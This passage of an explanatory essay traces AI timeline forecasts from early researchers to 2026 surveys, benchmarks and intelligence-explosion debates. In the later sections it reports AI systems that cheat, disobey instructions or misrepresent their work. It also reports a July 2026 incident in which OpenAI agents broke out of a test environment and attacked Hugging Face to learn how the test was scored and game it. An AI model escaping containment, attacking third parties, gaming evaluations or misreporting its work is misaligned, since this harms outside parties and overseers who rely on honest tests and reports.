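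The warning failed partly because the researchers who gave it had little control over the boom. They could moderate their own claims, but they could not make Lisp machines competitive or stop companies from selling expert systems for unsuitable tasks.

### What explains the gap?

Press distortion explains the Moon explorer claim, and it made the Navy's 1958 perceptron announcement sound worse than it was. But it cannot explain Dostert's prediction, which he made in a press release, SRI's proposal to the Air Force, which was not written for the public, or the letters Lighthill received.

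Competition for money had more influence. Patrick Winston, who succeeded Minsky as head of the MIT laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that when funds were scarce, he and other researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". This is good evidence because it was an embarrassing admission for a laboratory director. Military funding also affected how researchers described their work. SRI wanted to study perception, planning and learning, and it presented this research to the Air Force as work on reconnaissance.

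But researchers were also confident when they had little to gain. McCarthy bet his own money on computer chess. He attributed the failed predictions to the inventors' belief in their own formalisms, not to dishonesty. He was criticising the inventors at the time, so he had no reason to be kind. The letters to Lighthill are weaker evidence of sincerity, because some of the writers may have hoped to influence a funding decision.

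Sincere belief therefore seems the best explanation for the early forecasts, with competition for funds making them bolder. But that belief does not explain why the same people worked on boxes, blocks and chess. The most likely reason is that general intelligence was too distant to plan for. A grant lasts a few years, and its holder has to finish something in that time. McCarthy thought the field still needed conceptual breakthroughs, which nobody can schedule. Choosing small problems was a reasonable response, and does not show that the larger goal was insincere.

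Lenat could draw up a schedule for Cyc only because he assumed he already knew what the work was. If common sense consists mainly of facts that people can write down, a manager can estimate how many facts there are and how many people are needed to enter them. Lenat's team spent about three times as many person-years as he had originally estimated, and it was still adding facts in 2017.

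## How do today's expectations compare?

AI researchers now expect human-level machines much sooner than their predecessors did in 1972. The median answer was 50 years in Donald Michie's poll that year and 18 years in a December 2024 survey of published researchers. Some leaders of AI companies expect such machines within four years, which is sooner than Simon, Good or Minsky forecast in the 1960s. Today's forecasters also have better evidence, because they can measure how fast AI systems are improving. But most of the measurements cover programming, mathematics and puzzles, and there is no agreed way to use them to predict when a machine will be able to do everything a person can.

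### Surveys since 2006

In 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the 1956 workshop. The audience included all the workshop's surviving participants. Echoing the 1955 proposal, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose more than 50 years and 41% chose never. The organisers did not publish the votes, but Müller and Bostrom reported some of them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), alongside their own survey.

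The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project, which has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest results, collected in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, surveyed its standing panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In October, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

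Most of the results below are years by which respondents thought the machine had an even chance of existing.

| Asked in | Who answered | What the machine must do | Result | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 123 people at AI@50 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 81% said more than 50 years or never | Over 50 years |
| 2009 | 21 people at a conference on AGI | Do research at the level of a Nobel Prize | 2045 | 36 years |
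| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Reach human-level intelligence | 2050 | 39 years |
| 2012–13 | Four groups, 170 responses | Do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 | About 27 years |
| 2016 | 352 published AI researchers | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 published AI researchers | As in 2016 | 2059 | 37 years |
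| 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | As in 2016 | 2042 | 18 years |
| April–May 2026 | FRI's expert panel | Outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 24 years |
| October 2026 | 103 published AI researchers | Do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 66% said it existed or would within five years | Three to five years (median) |

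The four AI Impacts surveys are the easiest to compare because they used the same definition of machine intelligence. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024, because eight years passed and the expected date moved 19 years earlier. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time.

Part of that change may reflect who answered. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that the first two surveys went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences. The later two covered six conferences and journals. That difference cannot account for the further five-year change between 2023 and 2024.

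AI Impacts sent invitations for its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences. The answers were also about 21 months old when they were published, so the respondents had seen none of the systems of 2025 and 2026.

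FRI's experts had seen them and still gave a later date. They seem to be more cautious rather than to be using a stricter definition, since a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would also meet FRI's standard. Their median of 2050 leaves out the possibility that most of the panel would not agree that AGI existed by 2100, which the median panelist gave a 20% chance. Including it would make the year of even odds somewhat later than 2050.

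### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. In December 2024 the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer for every task. This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap, though differences in the definitions and questions may contribute to it.

The date for occupations is also less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by people, gives 2164 for the 2022 survey and 2116 for the 2023 survey, a difference of 48 years. The review also found that changing how the question is asked can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. For example, a survey can ask for the year when the chance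 reaches 50%, or for the chance by a particular year.

At AI@50, 46% of those who answered another question thought scientists would understand the brain's architecture well enough within 50 years to make a machine simulate human thought. Only 19% expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence by then. Some respondents may have thought that building the machine would take much longer than understanding the brain, but others probably hesitated because the question said "every".

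Müller and Bostrom tried to avoid such reactions by coining the term "high-level machine intelligence", so that their questions would not remind people of existing camps, and defining it by what a machine could do. They later thought they should have specified what "most" professions meant. One expert wrote back that he could not say what a typical human was.

Their results also depended on who answered. The largest of the four groups, with 72 of the 170 responses, had attended conferences on AGI, and its median was 2040. The median for the most-cited AI researchers was 2050, but only 29 of them replied. The widely quoted figure of 2040 for the whole survey therefore strongly reflects the views of people who had chosen to work on general intelligence.

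The Cybernews definition is much easier to meet than the others because it requires "a wide range" of tasks instead of all or most of them. That may be why 22% of Cybernews respondents thought AGI already existed. Someone could agree with them and also with FRI's panel that a machine able to outperform most professionals in every desk job is decades away.

### Who expects it soon, and who does not

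The earliest predicted dates for AGI come mostly from people at the AI companies and from independent forecasters who follow those companies closely. Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast a system that could build its own successor. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, gave a personal forecast in an interview, which People Matters covered in *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*. The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts of when a machine will pass particular tests.

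| Forecaster | What is to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lin | AI that matches or beats the best experts in almost every field | About the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI (a target) | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Clark | AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |

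The two Metaculus dates are four years apart because the second question requires harder tests, including assembling a complicated model car. OpenAI's target and Clark's forecast are only about AI research. A machine could automate that research without being able to do every other desk job, so comparing the two directly with FRI's forecast of 2050 exaggerates the disagreement. Lin's forecast is much harder to reconcile with FRI's.

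The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that Kokotajlo's median for this intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and that his co-authors' medians were later. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than its previous model had. By August 2026 the group had moved its dates slightly earlier again, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

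The sceptics disagree with these forecasts for different reasons. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects to the method, and told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He believes that human-level machines are possible, but that they will need to learn how the physical world works. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts the pace of progress, and in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes claims that AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the age of AGI might be beginning, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. Marcus rejected the claim within days.

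Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University objects to inferring AI's consequences from its capabilities. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, he argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects AI to amplify people's abilities, and advised his audience to develop skills that complement it. J. C. R. Licklider proposed a similar partnership in 1960, but expected it to be temporary.

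### More scale, new ideas or a mixture

Researchers no longer divide neatly into a symbolic camp and a connectionist one. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. No approach won a majority:

| Approach | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
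| Faster hardware | 37% |
| Large sets of data | 36% |
| Methods still completely unknown | 33% |
| Logic-based systems | 21% |
| No method will ever contribute | 18% |

The language models of the 2020s combine three items on this list: neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. Most of the current dispute is about whether larger networks, still faster hardware and more data will be enough to produce general machine intelligence.

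In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of AI research, with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. Confidence in current methods may have grown, but the two surveys used different questions and different respondents, and the second was small.

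Two-thirds of the Cybernews respondents thought AGI already existed or would within five years, and 52% thought it needed a breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% held both views (66 + 52 − 100), which is also surprising. In 1974 John McCarthy gave no date because he thought breakthroughs were needed. The Cybernews respondents may expect a breakthrough soon because far more people are now looking for one, with far more money, but they cannot know when it will come any better than McCarthy could.

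Scaling has also become harder. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises a report by an international panel that reviews the field every five years. The panel attributed the main advances since 2021 to larger models, more data and more computing power, but found that developers were running short of data and computing power. Developers have therefore put more effort into reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. This is a partial answer to critics who thought progress would stop when developers could no longer make networks much larger, although long reasoning also uses a lot of computing power.

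Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need to work with symbolic systems, and in practice many already do. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program. Ordinary software runs and scores each version, and the most promising ones become the starting point for further changes. This is a form of heuristic search in which the language models supply the rules of thumb.

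Mathematics offers a closer parallel with the Logic Theorist. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The Next Web counted 722 of them, all from a model that OpenAI had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language, so that a neural network generates the proofs and a symbolic program checks every step by explicit rules. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

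These combinations do not settle whether Marcus is right about general intelligence. A supporter of scaling can treat Lean as a tool that a network has learned to use, much as a person uses a calculator. Marcus can reply that the answer is reliable because of the tool. Both descriptions fit the same system, so the disagreement is partly about which component explains its success.

### From demonstrations to measured trends

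In 1957 Simon could point to only a few working programs, and there was no common scale on which to compare them. Forecasters today can plot dozens of AI systems on the same chart. The most influential chart comes from METR, a research organisation in California that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by themselves:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that software can mark.
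2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records or estimates how long each one takes them.
3. The AI system attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t grows. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. A system with a horizon of 12 hours and a k of 0.7 would succeed at about 81% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, 50% of those that take 12 hours, and 19% of those that take 96 hours.

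| System | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the fourth comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. The horizon grew about 200-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every four and a half months.

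Twelve hours is the most recent useful figure. In May 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are not suited to making them.

The horizon measures the length of tasks, not how long anyone could leave the system unsupervised, because the system fails half its attempts at tasks of that length. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic marking, whereas much real work depends on other people's preferences and on unwritten knowledge. A 12-hour horizon in programming does not imply a 12-hour horizon in law or plumbing.

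Even so, METR's trend is better evidence than the hardware trend Hans Moravec used in 1988, because it measures what the systems can do. Forecasters still have to judge how long a time horizon an AI would need to reach a given milestone. The AI Futures Project, for example, has to make this judgment when it uses the time horizon to estimate how much computing and research would produce an "automated coder". The group defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

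Progress has been even faster on two other tests. One is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best systems. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026 and reduced their number from 50 to 43.

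ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of an unfamiliar game without instructions. People can solve every game. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% when it released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% when the foundation ran it with software that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's memory. The 62.7% score is better for comparing systems, but the 37-point difference shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

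McCarthy's and Simon's generation also saw machines master one test after another, but success at chess turned out to be a poor guide to other abilities. A single system now does well at programming, mathematics and unfamiliar games, which is stronger evidence of generality than a program that could only play chess. But developers know which tests attract attention and can train their models on similar problems. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years, and that many models' training data contains leaked test material. A rising score therefore shows real progress on the test, but somewhat less progress in the abilities it is supposed to represent.

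### The intelligence explosion, sixty years on

Researchers have long disagreed about I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first AI Impacts survey, in which 29% of respondents thought the argument was probably correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and half thought it was probably wrong.

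Müller and Bostrom asked respondents how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within 30 years, of high-level machine intelligence first existing. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The most-cited researchers were more doubtful, with medians of 5% and 50%. Most respondents evidently expected Good's ultraintelligent machine to take more than a couple of years, if it came at all.

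Good had to argue from definitions, but AI systems now do some of the work of designing their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. The paper argues that companies may automate AI research before most other work, because the research is almost entirely digital, many of its results are easy to measure, and the companies already have the data and expertise. It also describes serious weaknesses. Current systems sometimes cheat, disobey instructions or misrepresent what they have done, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve.

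In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure, which is a reason for outsiders to treat it with caution. The company also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the other 74% took as long as before, and nobody could do the two parts at the same time. The pace would rise by a factor of:

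1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

On the same assumptions, Claude would have to do half the work to double the pace, and three-quarters to quadruple it. This model is crude, because AI can also make it practical to run experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. But it shows how Claude could do a large share of the work without speeding it up much, because the slowest remaining steps, such as waiting for a long training run, would still limit the pace.

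Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says this estimate is probably too high. The paper also reports a more direct comparison, in which Claude models and human researchers each decided what to do next in a research project. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

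Good's first step, self-improvement, has begun on a small scale. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, rewrites its own code, tests the result and keeps useful versions, including changes that make it better at making further changes. It improves only its tools and procedures, while the language model that does most of the reasoning stays the same. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* concludes that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. That is a fair summary of the evidence so far, since nobody has shown that each improvement makes the next one easier.

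### Money and belief

Competition for grants led some early researchers to exaggerate, and AI companies now have far more money at stake. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year. OpenAI's were above $40 billion, according to The Business Times. The companies also compete for money from investors, who have good reason to pay more if they believe general intelligence is close.

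Even warnings can serve a company's interests, because a product that might be dangerous also sounds powerful. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get very rich. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told interviewers that people should be suspicious of her too, because an AI laboratory pays her (reported in SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*).

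Financial interest cannot explain all the early dates. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and still expects very rapid progress, and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, most of whom do not work for the leading companies, have also moved their dates earlier. But according to Portfolio, the median expert on FRI's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories, and the size of that gap is suspicious. The heads may be promoting their companies, and they may also know more, since they see new models months before outsiders do. The gap alone does not show which explanation matters more.

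The 1960s are only a limited guide to what would happen if today's forecasts proved wrong. A laboratory that promised an intelligent machine in that decade had almost nothing to sell if the machine failed to appear. Today's companies already have customers who pay for programming and writing, so a missed date would reduce their value but not wipe out their income. They can therefore survive a wrong forecast more easily than the early laboratories could, although their investors could lose far more money.

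### Risk and the calls to slow down

Researchers have also become more worried about the outcome. In 1972, about half of those who answered Michie's question on an ultimate takeover by machines called the risk negligible. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% the year before, and a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

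The questions differ, and a 10% chance of a very large harm is hard to translate into Michie's categories. Some of the change may also reflect who was surveyed. In 2012 and 2013, the average estimate of an existential catastrophe was 18% across all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, but 8% among the most-cited researchers. In the 2024 survey of published researchers, the average was also 18%, so specialists now seem about as worried as the more philosophical groups were then.

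The issue became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could game it.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow development and let independent outsiders help evaluate its models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. The Serbelloni working party had already suggested audits of programs in 1972. But none of the founders who gave early dates for general machine intelligence seems to have asked colleagues to slow down, and Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built early.

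Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought the call did not go far enough. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, and that any of them could stop. The usual argument for acting together is that a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival, but a company could still slow down without stopping.

Researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9% in a year, but all these answers predate the attack on Hugging Face.

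Voters at AI@50 predicted when machines would match human intelligence. For the seventieth anniversary of its 1956 AI workshop, Dartmouth instead planned a conference on where AI should never replace human judgement and who is accountable when AI fails. The *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference* was scheduled for 29 to 31 October 2026, with some support from the Rockefeller Foundation.

If developers or governments slow down, many of today's forecasts will be harder to check. Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption, and AI Impacts set a similar condition. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The group presents the delay as a recommendation, not a prediction. If governments followed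 it, the absence of superintelligence in 2030 would not by itself show whether the original forecast had been wrong.

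## What does the record teach about forecasting AI?

The early failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident about when human-level machine intelligence will arrive, but they are weak evidence that today's forecasts are too early. The best-known claim about past forecasts is that they put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they are made. That claim is based on a small collection of forecasts, mostly from three groups of people, and surveys do not show the same pattern. Since 2016, forecasters have often expected narrower achievements in mathematics, writing and computer security to come later than they did.

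### Is AI always 20 years away?

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter searched the online literature and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline for its development. Armstrong and colleagues reduced each timeline to a single median year and calculated how many years after the prediction it fell.

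More than a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years away, and forecasts whose dates had already passed showed the same tendency. The predicted years still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even without the dates after 2100, and later forecasters agreed no more than earlier ones. Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence for the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

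Most forecasts fall outside the window, even though other writers have turned this result into a rule that AI is always about 20 years away. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues call this a persistent bias among experts, and point out that the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 24 years ahead, still fits the rule. Taken together, surveys fit it even less well than the forecasts, of which a little over a third fall in the window. The median wait was well over 25 years in Michie's 1972 poll and in AI Impacts' first two surveys, and only AI Impacts' two latest surveys have medians in the window.

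Repeatedly predicting that machine intelligence is the same number of years away is not necessarily a mistake either. Someone who thinks the chance of success is the same every year should give the same median wait until the machine arrives, just as a player trying to throw a six has the same expected wait after every failed throw. The early forecasters were wrong because their dates passed without such a machine, and the repetition is little further evidence against them.

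### Types of prediction

Armstrong and colleagues also sorted predictions by what they claim:

| Type | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Something will happen by a certain date | Turing's 1950 forecast for the imitation game |
| Scenario | If certain conditions hold, something will follow | If human-level AI is easy to copy and cheap to run, many people will lose their jobs |
| Plan | If someone carries out a plan, it will succeed | The Dartmouth proposal |
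| Issue or general statement | An approach, or the whole field, has a certain problem or property | Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic AI |

They then asked how the forecaster had reached the prediction. Some forecasters use a model of causes, extend a trend without knowing its causes, or compare the case with similar ones (the "outside view"). Others use philosophical arguments or rely on their own judgement, with or without expertise in AI.

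Many predictions mix these methods. Hans Moravec's hardware forecasts, for example, combined a trend in prices with his own judgement that intelligence would follow.

Research on experts in other fields suggests that AI researchers will be poor at predicting when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. Experts tend to do well at repeated tasks that they can break into parts and that give quick feedback. Human-level machine intelligence will arrive only once, and a forecaster may wait decades to learn whether a prediction was right. That is a better argument against trusting precise dates than the clustering of forecasts around 20 years.

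### The finding that came from a spreadsheet error

In a 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala had used the same database to conclude that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This would suggest that AI researchers have no special knowledge of when human-level machines will arrive. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public version of the data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. She traced the finding to an error in building and interpreting a spreadsheet.

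Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, agreed and explained that the false conclusion came from a misunderstanding about what his codes for the data meant. He added that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had made their data freely available.

The correction removes one piece of evidence that experts predict no better than other people, but it does not show that they predict better. The main clustering result still holds, because counting the forecasts between 15 and 25 years does not require knowing who the experts were. But the false finding still circulates. Armstrong and colleagues repeated it in 2014, before the correction, and Sarma and colleagues quoted it in 2026, ten years after the correction.

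### Who made the forecasts?

Muehlhauser looked at who had made the 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the MIRI collection. Besides the five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 came from futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s or were in regular contact with people who did. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a writer interested in the technological transformation of humanity, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these groups supplied 46 of the 65 forecasts, or 71%. (Muehlhauser counts 29 others, which would make 75 in all, so one of his figures must be wrong.)

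Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, Nils Nilsson of the Shakey project and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, but they all answered much the same questions within a two-year period. Their interviews make up more than a third of the collection, so that portion cannot show whether or how forecasts change over decades.

The search also favoured certain social circles. MIRI had created LessWrong, which published most of Kruel's interviews, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had been very active on one of the mailing lists. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with more contacts in machine learning would have found a fairly different set of forecasts.

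AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* re-examined the MIRI collection and found a correlation of 0.13 between when a forecast was made and how many years away it put AI, so the date accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Most of the forecasts were from the previous decade or two, and AI Impacts warned that they reveal little about long-run trends. The low correlation is therefore only weak evidence that forecasters have always expected AI to be about the same number of years away.

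All six forecasts from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the median. If each had an even chance of doing so, this would happen by luck only once in 64 times (½⁶). The early forecasters influenced one another, so a chance result is more likely than that. Still, the six forecasts suggest that early public forecasters were more optimistic than later ones, which contradicts the idea that the wait never changes.

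As Muehlhauser suggests, sceptics may also have had less reason than optimists to publish a date, which can badly distort the record. Suppose that 25 of 100 researchers expect general machine intelligence within 20 years and 75 expect it later. If 40% of the first group publish a date but only 4% of the second do, there will be ten early dates and three late ones, so the optimists will make up more than three-quarters of the published forecasts despite being a quarter of the field.

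These percentages are invented, but the bias seems to be real. According to AI Impacts (2015), the median date in surveys is about a decade later than in voluntary public statements. Surveys of AI researchers have a selection problem too, since people who think human-level machines are achievable are more likely to choose the field. In *AI Timelines*, AI Impacts estimates that such biases amount to decades and expects them to be stronger among people who work specifically on AGI.

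Historians then add to the bias by quoting Simon's forecast much more often than Shannon's doubts.

### How much should the early failures count?

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work this out. It compares how probable the evidence would be if each of two hypotheses were true:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis ÷ its probability under the second)

The following example is an illustration, not an estimate. The optimists believe that the chance of building the machine is the same every year and that the median wait is 20 years. Their critics also believe in a constant yearly chance, but think the median wait is 200 years. The chance that nobody succeeds within t years is:

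½^(t ÷ median wait)

After 40 years without success:

- if the optimists are right, the chance of this was ½^(40 ÷ 20) = 0.25;
- if the critics are right, it was ½^(40 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.87.

The failure was therefore about 3.5 times as probable on the critics' view as on the optimists' (0.87 ÷ 0.25), which shifts the odds against the optimists by that factor. An observer who began by thinking both views equally likely should then give the optimists a 22% chance of being right, and one who began 80% sure of the optimists should be 53% sure. After 70 years, roughly the time since the Dartmouth workshop, the factor is about 9.

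The shift after 40 years is modest because a forecaster with a median of 20 years already allows a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 40. But someone who was 90% sure of success within 20 years, again with a constant yearly chance, allowed only a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of 40 years without it, so the same failure shifts the odds 87 to 1 against that person. The record therefore counts much more heavily against Simon's flat statement that machines would do any work within twenty years than against a cautious colleague who thought success within twenty years was as likely as not.

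A critic also cannot give a failed forecast more weight because many people made it. If ten researchers shared a theory and expected the same machine, its absence is one piece of evidence against the theory, not ten.

New evidence can reverse the result. If something happens that is ten times as likely on the optimists' view as on the critics', the observer who had fallen to 22% should rise to 74%. But this ratio is hard to choose, and the failures of the 1960s cannot resolve disagreements about current evidence. People who think METR's time horizons measure progress towards general intelligence will choose a large ratio, and people who think they mainly measure skill at tidy programming tasks will choose one close to 1.

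Assuming that the chance of achieving human-level AI is the same every year also affects the forecast. Moravec expected no human-level machine until hardware became powerful enough, so its absence in the 1990s was not evidence against his forecast. A year of work by a few dozen researchers sharing slow computers was also a much weaker attempt than a year of work today.

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built this point into a forecasting method in 2021. Sarma and colleagues explain that he started from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has not happened yet from the number of failed attempts. In its simplest form, after n failures the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is:

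m ÷ (n + m + 1)

If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success in the next 20 years is 20 ÷ 91, or 22%. If attempts are measured by work instead, and researchers do as much work in the next 20 years as in the previous 70, the chance is 70 ÷ 141, or about 50%.

The simple rule is too crude to use unchanged because it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Davidson's version lets the user choose a lower starting probability. His central estimates ranged from the 2030s to around the middle of the century, and the earlier dates came from the rapid growth in computing used for AI research. So even a forecaster who looks only at past failures can reach an early date, depending on what counts as an attempt.

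### Forecasts that were too cautious

AI Impacts' 2016 survey covered particular achievements as well as general intelligence. Some of the predicted dates have passed, and machines have reached other achievements early. The second column gives the year by which respondents thought each achievement had an even chance of being possible.

| Achievement | Forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | About on time; the program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
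| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Missed |
| Write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade | 2026 | About three years early, with GPT-4 |
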